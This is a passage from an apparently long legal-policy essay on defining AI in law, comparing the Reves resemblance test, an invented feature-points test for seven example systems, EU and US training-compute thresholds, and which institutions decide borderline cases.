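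The same statute also has a numerical rule, which excludes notes that fall due within nine months. All nine justices agreed on the resemblance test but split five to four on the nine-month rule, because it was unclear whether a note payable on demand falls due immediately or when the holder asks for the money.

### A loan of $1.8 billion

In April 2014, JP Morgan and other banks arranged a $1.775 billion loan to Millennium, a California company that tested urine for drugs, and sold the loan in portions to about 400 funds and institutions. The US Department of Justice was already investigating Millennium. In 2015, the company agreed to pay $256 million to settle with the government and then filed for bankruptcy. A trustee acting for the lenders sued the banks under state securities laws. In *Kirschner v. JP Morgan Chase Bank, N.A.* (2023), the Second Circuit applied the four factors from *Reves*.

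| Factor | The cooperative's notes | The Millennium loan |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | The cooperative wanted capital and buyers wanted interest | Lenders wanted interest, but Millennium mostly wanted to pay its shareholders and old debts |
| Distribution | Offered to 23,000 members and to the public | Institutions only, and none could resell to an individual |
| Public expectations | Advertised as investments | Lenders certified that they were experienced and had judged the risk for themselves |
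| Other protection | No collateral or insurance | Millennium's assets as collateral, and guidance from bank regulators |
| Result | Security | Not a security |

Only the motives favoured calling the Millennium loan a security, and only slightly. The Second Circuit concluded that the loan strongly resembled an item on the list, which the court described as "loans issued by banks for commercial purposes".

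That item had changed since *Reves*, where it covered bank loans for current operations. The Second Circuit had used the broader wording in *Banco Espanol*, a 1992 case about portions of bank loans, and carried it over to Millennium. Of the $1.775 billion, Millennium planned to pay $1.27 billion to its shareholders, which is hard to describe as current operations. The court might well have reached the same result by adding syndicated loans (loans from a group of lenders) to the list, but it would then have had to defend the addition openly. Instead, it paraphrased an existing item and so widened the exception without discussing the change. A list of examples in AI guidelines could grow in the same way.

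The factors don't carry equal weight, either. In a footnote, the Second Circuit explains that the public's reasonable expectations can make something a security even if the other three factors point against it. The trustee argued that expectations could therefore count only in favour of finding a security, relying on another federal appeals court that had called this factor a "one-way ratchet" in 1998. The Second Circuit disagreed and counted the lenders' expectations against him, so thirty-three years after *Reves*, courts had still not settled how this factor works.

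### Can anyone predict the result?

Critics have complained about the test since at least 1994, when Cody, in *The Dysfunctional "Family Resemblance" Test*, was still asking which mortgage notes are securities. Fintech and Digital Assets' *The Limits of Applying Reves v. Ernst & Young to DeFi* (2022), a law firm's blog post, calls the test a "grab-bag of legal concepts". DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services that run on software without a bank in the middle. Its users often get a digital token as a receipt for a deposit, and the post finds it unclear how the test would apply to these tokens. It argues that applying the test to such new products without further guidance raises a question of fair notice, which was also Holmes's concern about the stolen aeroplane.

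*Kirschner* gives these critics some support. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Affirms Syndicated Loans Are Not Securities, Avoiding Market Disruption* (2023), a ruling that syndicated loans are securities would have disrupted a $2.5 trillion market. Nobody in that market could be sure whether the loans were securities until an appeals court ruled. The judges asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces securities law, for its opinion, but after several extensions its staff replied that they were not in a position to file one.

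Lawyers also disagreed about how much the ruling settled. Loeb's *Syndicated Loans are [Still] Not Securities* (2024) warns that the test is "intensely fact-dependent", so the decision covers only this loan. Torys' *Syndicated term loans are not considered securities for now* (2023) also sees some remaining uncertainty and advises lenders to draft their agreements carefully. The loan industry's trade association, LSTA, is more optimistic and finds "very clear ground rules" in the opinion that lenders can follow to stay outside securities law. By March 2024, after the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case, Winston's *Second Circuit's Holding That Syndicated Loan Notes Are Not Securities Stands* (2024) was telling lenders they needn't comply with securities laws when they sell such loans to one another in the ordinary way.

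These views are compatible. A lender that bars sales to individuals, requires consent to transfers and gets buyers to certify their experience has copied the facts of a decided case and can expect the same result, but someone with a new kind of product has no such case to copy. Earlier decisions fit together fairly well. In *Banco Espanol*, the court held that portions of loans sold to 11 institutions under strict limits on resale were not securities. Two years later, in *Pollack*, it let investors go ahead with a claim over portions of mortgages that, they alleged, sellers had offered to the general public without restriction.

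Decided cases make a test more predictable only if people bring cases and products stay similar long enough for earlier decisions to apply. Banks make the same kind of loan year after year. Software changes faster, and companies that use doubtful systems seldom want a court to examine them. A resemblance test for AI would therefore probably start less predictable than the test for notes and improve more slowly, unless a regulator published its decisions.

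### A points test for the seven systems

An invented test shows how counting features would work for AI. No legislature has proposed it. It has five features:

- **A.** No person wrote the rule that links input to output.
- **B.** The system searches or reasons over knowledge that people have encoded.
- **C.** No short list of rules explains an output.
- **D.** The system does many different tasks.
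- **E.** It takes several steps without a person's approval.

| System | A | B | C | D | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benefits spreadsheet | | | | | | 0 |
| 2. Expert system | | ✓ | | | | 1 |
| 3. Chess program | | ✓ | ✓ | | | 2 |
| 4. Credit scorer, logistic regression | ✓ | | | | | 1 |
| 5. Credit scorer, neural network | ✓ | | ✓ | | | 2 |
| 6. Tax calculator | ✓ | | | | | 1 |
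| 7. Chatbot | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |

A few of the ticks are debatable. The expert system gets none for C because a doctor can read the few rules that led to a diagnosis. The chess program gets one because its choice of move may depend on millions of positions. The tax calculator gets its tick for A because a coding model wrote the program. If the legislators who set the tax rates count as the authors of the rule, the calculator's score falls to 0.

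With a threshold of one, the test covers everything, even the tax calculator, except the spreadsheet. With a threshold of three, it covers only the chatbot.

A threshold of two covers the neural credit scorer, the chatbot and the chess program but not the logistic regression, so a program that plays a board game has to comply with the law and one that refuses people loans does not. This odd result occurs because every feature earns one point, whatever it has to do with the law's purpose. The chess program earns two points for searching through moves and being hard to explain, even though nothing depends on its output, while the regression earns only one. Changing the threshold doesn't help, since any threshold low enough to cover the regression also covers the chess program.

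Drafters could give the features different weights. Suppose feature A is worth three points, the others are worth one each, and the threshold is three. The regression scores 3 and the chess program 2, so only the regression meets the threshold. But the tax calculator also scores 3. It has the same listed features as the regression, so no weights can separate the two. A law that should cover only one of them needs a feature that isn't on the list.

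The obvious feature to add is how a system is used, in keeping with Schuett's risk-based approach. A system has feature F if its output strongly affects whether someone gets a job, a loan, a public benefit or medical treatment. If F is worth one point, the spreadsheet scores 1, the expert system 2, the regression 2 and the neural scorer 3. With a threshold of two, the law covers both credit scorers and the expert system, but it still covers the chess program, because adding a feature never lowers a score. Giving F two points and raising the threshold to three excludes the chess program.

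| Rule | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| One point each, threshold one | All except the spreadsheet |
| One point each, threshold two | Chess program, neural scorer, chatbot |
| One point each, threshold three | Chatbot |
| Three points for A, threshold three | Both credit scorers, tax calculator, chatbot |
| F added with one point, threshold two | Expert system, chess program, both credit scorers, chatbot |
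| F added with two points, threshold three | Expert system, both credit scorers, chatbot |

The bottom row gives results many people would like, since it covers the chatbot and the systems that diagnose patients and refuse loans, and leaves out chess and tax calculations. But three numbers and a new feature were chosen to get these seven known cases right, so the fit is weak evidence that the test will get an eighth right. For example, a facial recognition system that the police use to find suspects learned from photographs, and nobody can explain its matches briefly, so it scores 2 and falls outside the law unless someone thought to include policing in F. The benefits spreadsheet scores 2 from F alone, so it also stays out, even if it wrongly stops someone's payments.

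The disjunction argument is useful here as a drafting tool. Written out, the bottom row covers any system with a consequential use and at least one of the features A to E, plus any system with at least three of those features. This wording has the same effect as the points table and is much easier to read. It also makes the policy clear, so legislators could debate whether they want the second half, which covers a chatbot that only writes birthday poems. Deleting it would leave a required use combined with a broad idea of AI, which is roughly how the AI Act's definition works together with Annex III.

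### Where counting helps

A cluster test has two advantages over a definition whose conditions must all hold. One is that a single disputed feature often doesn't change the result. The European definition depends almost entirely on "infers", which Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, find vague and ambiguous when they apply it to real examples. If the threshold is two, an official could be wrong about two of the chatbot's features and still classify it correctly. This protection is much weaker near the threshold. The chess program and the neural scorer both have exactly two points, so a dispute about either feature decides the case. A lender using the neural scorer could attach three main reasons to each refusal, claim that a short list of rules now explains the output, and reduce the scorer's total to one point.

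The other advantage is that a feature can describe where a rule came from, even if the finished program infers nothing. For example, the table of fixed scores that a lender copies from its neural network gets a 2, the same as the network, because no person wrote the rule linking applicants to scores and a table with thousands of entries has no short explanation.

Both advantages depend on drafters choosing good features, and the test is still vague. Someone must decide what counts as a "short list" or "many different tasks", and lawyers can dispute each such phrase.

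### Do any AI laws work this way?

Apparently no AI statute defines its subject by requiring some number of features from a longer list, or by weighing them. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) finds that existing and proposed laws almost always use a definition from one of four families. These include the five-part list in the 2019 US defence act, the OECD's definition, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act's "automated decision system", which classifies systems by their effect on decisions, not their technical abilities. The five-part list amounts to a count with a threshold of one, since any entry is enough. The OECD's definition requires every element except adaptiveness.

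A few texts come closer to weighing features. Freshfields' *AI technology*, a guide for lawyers, quotes a US bill called the FUTURE of AI Act, under which a system uses AI to a greater degree "the more human-like" it is within the context of its tasks. By that standard the chatbot uses a great deal of AI and the spreadsheet hardly any. The bill set no threshold at which a system counts as AI, which was tolerable in a bill to set up an advisory committee but would make the test useless for deciding who has to pay a fine. The 2019 defence act has nearly the same wording as the bill about varying and unpredictable circumstances, but omits the sentence about human likeness.

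The closest thing to a proposal for a cluster test came from the European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers, while the Commission was preparing its guidelines on the definition. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, and Bernhard Nessler, a machine learning researcher, developed a "three-factor approach". The *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) lists the factors as the amount of data or specialist knowledge used in development, the extent to which a system creates know-how while it runs, and the degree to which its outputs are formally undetermined.

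These factors are matters of degree, whereas the invented test marks each feature as present or absent. The neural scorer and the expert system both do well on data or knowledge but poorly on the other two factors, because neither learns in use and both always give the same answer to the same question. The spreadsheet does poorly on all three. The chatbot does well on at least two, because it has an enormous amount of data behind it and can give different answers to the same question. The chess program's result depends largely on whether its hand-written scoring function counts as a lot of specialist knowledge or a little, and the regression's on whether a few thousand old loans count as a lot of data. Any boundary will have to set cutoffs on quantities like these.

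Wendehorst and Nessler wanted to distinguish complex AI from simple tools such as spelling and grammar checkers, which they thought the Commission's guidelines might wrongly include. Those guidelines, published two weeks before the webinar, kept to the seven elements of Article 3(1).

Resemblance still plays a part in legal advice. CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, a law firm's explanation, takes the Act's examples, such as translation software and chatbots, as a rough guide and suggests that the more a technology has in common with them, the more likely it is to be an AI system. This is a family-resemblance test without Marshall's four factors, and it wouldn't help a client much in deciding whether a regression model is an AI system. The AI Act itself gives the Commission several criteria to consider together when deciding which very powerful models should have extra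 duties, but the Act already covers those models.

AI legislators could borrow the presumption more easily than any other part of *Reves*. Linklaters had hoped the Commission would presume that, for the time being, only certain technologies such as machine learning are AI. An authority that wanted to include a rule-based system would then have had to argue for it. Under *Reves*, by contrast, a note counts as a security until someone shows that it resembles an exception. For software that decides about loans or benefits, presuming coverage makes more sense, because the company that runs the system knows how it works, while the regulator and the person it turned down usually don't. A lender with a plain regression that it says is easy to explain could still try to rebut the presumption, but it would have to explain the model to show that it resembles an exempt kind of software.

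## Numerical thresholds and the power to look past them

Officials have less to argue about when a law sets a number than when it uses a cluster test with phrases such as "many different tasks". For the most powerful AI models, the European Union and three American states count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places.

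Large language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computers do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 7.5 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7.5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

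### The thresholds

| Text | Threshold | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Probably a general-purpose AI model | Non-binding, from July 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26; $500 million in revenue | Frontier model; large developer | In force |
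| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act describes a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it couldn't write a precise list of those tasks, so it uses compute as a rough substitute. Its first draft set the threshold at 10^22 floating-point operations, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 because the models below that level among its examples came from academics and non-profits.

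The 10^23 figure is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a very versatile model below 10^23 can still qualify. The Commission wanted a figure typical of models with a billion parameters, the size that one of the Act's recitals treats as a sign of generality. Of its eight examples, the only one below 10^23 has 3.8 billion parameters, more than any of the others, so it meets the recital's figure but not the Commission's.

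A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this would be hard to judge case by case, the Act presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, as amended in July 2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

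California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold ten times higher. It applies to "frontier developers", who must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York originally defined large developers as those that spent more than $100 million on compute. It has since adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois closely follows both states, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and adds the audits.

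A revenue threshold applies to the company rather than the model. It exempts small firms, as intended, but it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell yet.

Compute thresholds avoid one serious problem with vague wording. A developer can't know before training whether its model will match the most advanced ones, but it does know roughly how many operations training will use, because it has to book the computers in advance. The AI Act relies on this when it requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 operations. Usually only the developer knows the true figure, so it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a model crosses the threshold.

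### Which operations count

A compute threshold still needs a written definition of what counts toward the total. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it makes exceptions and warns that the list may change.

Compute used for fine-tuning, meaning further training after the main run, counts toward a model's training compute total if the original provider does it. Compute used to generate synthetic data, which a developer produces with a model and then trains on, usually counts as well. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. If the data are publicly accessible, none of that compute counts, because nobody could tell the data apart from other public text. A developer could lower its total by putting its synthetic data online.

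Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, is a harder case. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model toward the small model's total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and distils it into one that takes 10^24. The small model may keep much of the large one's ability, yet it is far below the threshold. But the Commission also treats whatever a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make it unclear where a model begins and ends. If the small model is a later stage of the large one, it is above the threshold. The guidelines don't clearly settle which view is right.

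The American statutes are less detailed. They count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, but don't mention synthetic data or distillation. New York's original act did cover distilled models if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the original, has no such clause. A court could conclude that legislators meant to exclude distilled models, or only that they were copying California.

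### Two models on either side of the line

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each train a model of the same design with 200 billion parameters. Alder trains on 7.5 trillion tokens, which takes 0.9 × 10^25 operations, and Birch trains on 9.2 trillion, which takes 1.1 × 10^25.

The two models differ only in that Birch's was trained on 23% more text. Both are far above 10^23, so both companies have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only Birch has the duties for systemic risk, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists as testing the model (including with deliberate attacks), assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft. If both companies give their models away under an open licence, Alder may be exempt from much of the documentation, but Birch isn't.

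The companies may be wrong about which side of the threshold they are on. The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. Alder's estimate of 0.9 could then mean an actual figure between 0.63 and 1.17, and Birch's 1.1 a figure between 0.77 and 1.43, so Alder may have used more compute than Birch.

If Alder improves its model after release with another 1.2 × 10^24 operations, its total rises to 1.02 × 10^25 and it has the same duties as Birch. If one of Alder's customers did the same extra training, the finished model would be the same, but nobody would have the extra duties. Under the guidelines, a customer normally becomes the provider of a modified model only by using more than a third of the original compute, here 3 × 10^24 operations.

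In California the equivalent figures are 0.9 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26 training operations, and the difference in duties is larger. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties as a frontier developer if its largest model is at the lower figure, and all of them if it is at the higher one.

### Holmes on arbitrary lines

Justice Holmes defended lines like these in his 1928 dissent in *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman*. Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages but exempted debts that fell due within five years, and the Supreme Court's majority held that this distinction denied taxpayers equal treatment. Holmes argued that because the law distinguishes night from day and childhood from maturity, somebody has to fix the point where one becomes the other. Any such point looks arbitrary if one forgets why it is needed, since a point slightly to either side would do nearly as well.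 He concluded that judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

That is a good answer to Birch, which complains that its model is almost the same as Alder's. If the line moved to 1.2 × 10^25, the next company above it would have the same complaint.

But Holmes's argument doesn't justify the size of the jump. The rule is still "bumpy" in Kolber's sense, and legislators can smooth it by adding duties in smaller steps, without giving up fixed lines. The EU does this to a limited extent, with one set of duties for general-purpose models and a heavier set for those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Holmes also assumed that the line was somewhere near a reasonable place, and a number that was reasonable in 2023 may not be now.

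### A fixed number and a moving frontier

The Commission expects the level of ability meant by "the most advanced models" to rise as models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until somebody changes it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

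Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Counts of existing models are uncertain because developers often keep their compute figures private and outsiders have to estimate them. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a figure of more than 30 above 10^25, which it attributes to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, but the same website elsewhere gives 12. Either count would probably include OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which is no longer among the most advanced models.

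The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the threshold "initial" and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it over time. More efficient hardware takes more ordinary models over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, while better algorithms let developers build capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. No single number can exclude those ordinary models and also include the capable ones trained with less compute.

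Legislators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule that included every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. But a developer would have to know the size of its competitors' training runs to tell whether the law covered it, so a relative threshold would lose much of the certainty that makes a fixed number attractive.

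Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The amended Act of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25, and enforcement began six days later.

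In California, only a new statute can change the threshold. A state department must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks.

### Rebuttal and designation

The AI Act also lets the Commission depart from the threshold in individual cases, in either direction. When Birch notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, using test results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. The burden of proof is on Birch, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safety measures don't help, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that the model still poses. Birch must also carry out its duties while it waits for an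 answer. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so Birch has an easier case at 1.1 × 10^25 than at 5 × 10^25, which makes the rule somewhat less abrupt than the number alone suggests.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. Alder's new duties would begin only when the Commission informed it of the decision, so it can rely on the threshold until then. After six months, it could ask for a reassessment if it had new reasons.

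Let C mean that a model's compute is above 10^25, R that its provider has rebutted the presumption, and D that the Commission has designated it. In practice the rule for systemic risk is then

systemic risk ⇔ (C ∧ ¬R) ∨ D.

In principle, a model below the threshold can also qualify without a designation if tests show that it has the necessary capabilities, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines did not yet specify those tests.

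Power R corrects over-inclusion, and power D corrects under-inclusion. Schauer's point about officials who stretch a rule matters less here because the legislators openly granted both powers. The three American laws give officials neither power over an individual model.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

To designate a model, the Commission has to take into account seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. In shortened form they are:

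- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- (e) results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- (f) its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union use it;
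- (g) the number of registered end users.

The annex sets out a cluster test with no necessary criterion, no weights and no pass mark, which makes it more open than the points tests for the seven systems. Even the threshold of 10,000 businesses establishes only that a model has a wide reach, and the Commission still has to decide whether that amounts to systemic risk. European law therefore combines a closed rule for most models with an open one.

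The criteria also overlap. Since C ≈ 6 × P × D, the first two largely determine the third. The Commission recommends compute as a measure because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. An official who simply counted criteria would therefore count the same fact three times. This matters most for a small model that is unusually capable for its compute, the sort of model that designation is needed for. It would look unimpressive on (a), on the size of its data and on (c). The evaluations in (e) are much better evidence of what it can do, and the Commission is free to rely mainly on them, but the annex contains no instruction to do so.

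Criteria (f) and (g) measure popularity because a model can qualify by its impact as well as its capabilities. A mediocre model with a hundred million users could therefore be designated.

### The test systems

Among the seven test systems, only the chatbot contains a model anywhere near these thresholds. The resulting duties fall on the model's provider, which may not be the company that built the chatbot.

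The spreadsheet, the expert system, the chess program and the tax calculator have no training compute, although the coding model that wrote the calculator may have taken more than 10^25 operations to train. Training a neural credit scorer with 10,000 weights on a million loans for 100 passes takes about 6 × 10^4 × 10^6 × 100 = 6 × 10^12 operations. That is less than a ten-billionth of the lowest threshold, and the logistic regression needs far less.

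Adjusting compute thresholds would not make them useful for regulating credit scorers, because the harm a credit scorer can do depends on how the lender uses it and hardly at all on how much computation went into it. The thresholds are a reasonable way to single out very capable general models, but a law that relied on them alone would not protect a person refused a loan because of a credit score. The AI Act can use them because its definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) and its list of high-risk uses cover that person separately.

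## Who decides unforeseen cases, and how consistently

Weitz wrote that a new case under an open concept calls for "some sort of decision on our part". Anyone can decide whether a new book counts as a novel, but somebody has to settle whether a credit-scoring program is legally an AI system. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. No institution has a similar power over the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), so whoever first encounters an unforeseen case has to decide it, and others may later disagree.

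### Four European institutions

The European legislature could settle any case by amending the definition, but it works slowly. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. The Commission proposed the first formal amendments in November 2025, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that they took effect on 27 July 2026. Legislators hurried to finish in those eight months because the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply in August.

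One of the amendments covers a case missing from the 2024 list of prohibited practices, software that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute bans AI systems intended for this. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images if the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals exclude cartoonish pictures and apps for trying on clothes. Legislators decided this case, but somebody will now have to decide what counts as realistic or adequate. The ban covers only AI systems, so it also depends on the definition in Article 3(1).

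The Commission can act faster through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if they extend the period. It can use them to change the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold. The 2026 amendments also require it to specify, by August 2027, where product safety laws already protect people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements. None of these powers lets it change the definition of an AI system.

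The European Commission can clarify the definition only through non-binding guidelines, in which it states that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still have some legal effect. EU courts have held that the Commission can't depart from its guidelines without a good reason when it sets fines. But in *Expedia* (2012), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a Commission notice on minor infringements did not bind national authorities. If the same reasoning applies to AI, one country's authority could decide that a credit scorer using logistic regression is not an AI system, as the guidelines seem to imply, while a neighbouring country's authority treats the same scorer as high-risk.

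National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, will usually be the first officials to look at a system that may not count as AI. If an authority restricts a system and the problem extends beyond its country, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, and if anyone does, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. No such review follows when an authority concludes that a system isn't AI and closes the file. The procedure can therefore correct an authority that reads the definition too broadly, but will seldom catch one that reads it too narrowly.

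Under the recitals to the EU's 2026 amendments, the Commission and national authorities should prevent inconsistent interpretations, among other things. The recitals also attribute part of an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to the late creation of national supervision. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A single supervisor should make decisions more uniform, but the Office's new work mainly concerns systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and hardly anyone disputes that those are AI. National authorities still supervise most credit-scoring systems.

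### A phone bill and a road accident

The first cases about the AI Act to reach the Court of Justice came from Bulgaria's Sofia District Court. In one, a telephone company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic billing fell under Article 86. Article 86, which was not due to apply until August 2026, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems.

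The Bulgarian court sent the Court of Justice seventeen questions, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). It asked, for example, whether it could demand the company's source code, but not whether the billing software was an AI system. (The questions mention "Article 3(1)" several times, but they mean that article of two consumer protection directives, not of the AI Act.) If people wrote the rules that turn calls and tariffs into a bill, the software is much like an ordinary tax calculator and probably falls outside the Act. The Court of Justice rejected the same court's second request in the dispute as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

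The other case is a dispute between two insurers. An expert witness used software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The first of the court's ten questions is whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" is high-risk when it helps an expert write a report for a judge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, notes that Annex III refers to systems used by judicial authorities or on their behalf, and that an expert isn't a judicial authority. It adds that an error in the software would end up in the judgment regardless of who ran it.

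The word "or" in that question skips a step, because a program that only generates automated outcomes can't be a high-risk AI system unless it is an AI system. An accident simulator that applies the laws of motion poses the same problem as traditional weather forecasting, which Margaret Mitchell thought the definition covered by mistake. But the Court could avoid the issue by holding that experts fall outside Annex III whatever software they use. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) doubted that either Bulgarian case could yet succeed under Article 86.

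A ruling on the definition needs a party who raises the point and a national court that refers it. The Court of Justice usually takes more than a year to answer. Its answer normally applies to the past as well, because the Court sees itself as explaining what the law has always meant.

The Court can sometimes protect people without deciding what AI is. EU Law Radar discusses the Court's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that someone would repay and passed it to a bank. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under data protection law if the bank "draws strongly on" it. That law doesn't define AI, so the ruling applies whether the agency uses a neural network or a logistic regression.

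### American judges after *Loper Bright*

In the United States, judges used to leave many such questions to government agencies, because the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear federal statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best interpretation themselves. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

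Suppose a federal agency announces that a benefits spreadsheet doesn't make "decisions" under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Before 2024, if the word was unclear, a court would probably have had to accept the agency's reading. Now the court would decide for itself. At the hearing in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example and doubted that Congress would want judges to settle policy questions about it.

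The change has an advantage for companies, though, because a court's interpretation is harder to reverse than an agency's. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could replace one reasonable interpretation with another, so the meaning of a statute might change every four years. But regional appeals courts can disagree for years before the Supreme Court takes a case.

Congress can avoid much of the problem by expressly giving an agency the power to define a term. The *Loper Bright* majority accepted this, and in such cases judges mainly check that the agency has stayed within its authority. The decision concerns how federal courts read federal statutes, but California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, and state courts follow their own rules on how much weight to give an agency's view.

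### Deciders compared

| Decider | Speed | Binding force | Notice to firms | Systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU legislature | Eight months for the 2026 amendments, over three years for the Act | Binds everyone | Good, since laws usually apply some time after publication | Legislators can add a grace period |
| Commission, delegated act | Months | Binds everyone, but can't change the definition of an AI system | Good, because of the objection period | Depends on the act |
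| Commission, guidelines | As fast as the Commission chooses | Not binding on courts or, probably, national authorities | Public, but a court may disagree | No firm protection |
| National authority | Case by case | Binds the company, which can appeal | Often none until the authority investigates | It can order changes or withdrawal |
| EU Court of Justice | Usually over a year after a referral | Binds courts and authorities throughout the EU | None before the ruling | The ruling normally covers past conduct |
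| US federal courts | Often years, with appeals | Binds the parties, and lower courts through precedent | None before the ruling | The ruling normally covers past conduct |

The AI Act limits the effect of a late ruling on old systems. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A footnote next to the passage on regression in the Commission's guidelines gives August 2026 as the cut-off for this "grandfathering", but legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments also clarified which systems benefit. The exemption does not cover prohibited practices.

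Suppose a lender has scored applicants with a regression since 2024, and the Court of Justice rules in 2029 that such scorers are AI systems. The lender could keep using its old formula without the high-risk duties, while a competitor that introduced an identical formula in 2028 would have to comply. It is also unclear whether the lender would lose its exemption by refitting the weights to new loans, which would keep the form of the equation but change the answer for some applicants.

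### Fair notice

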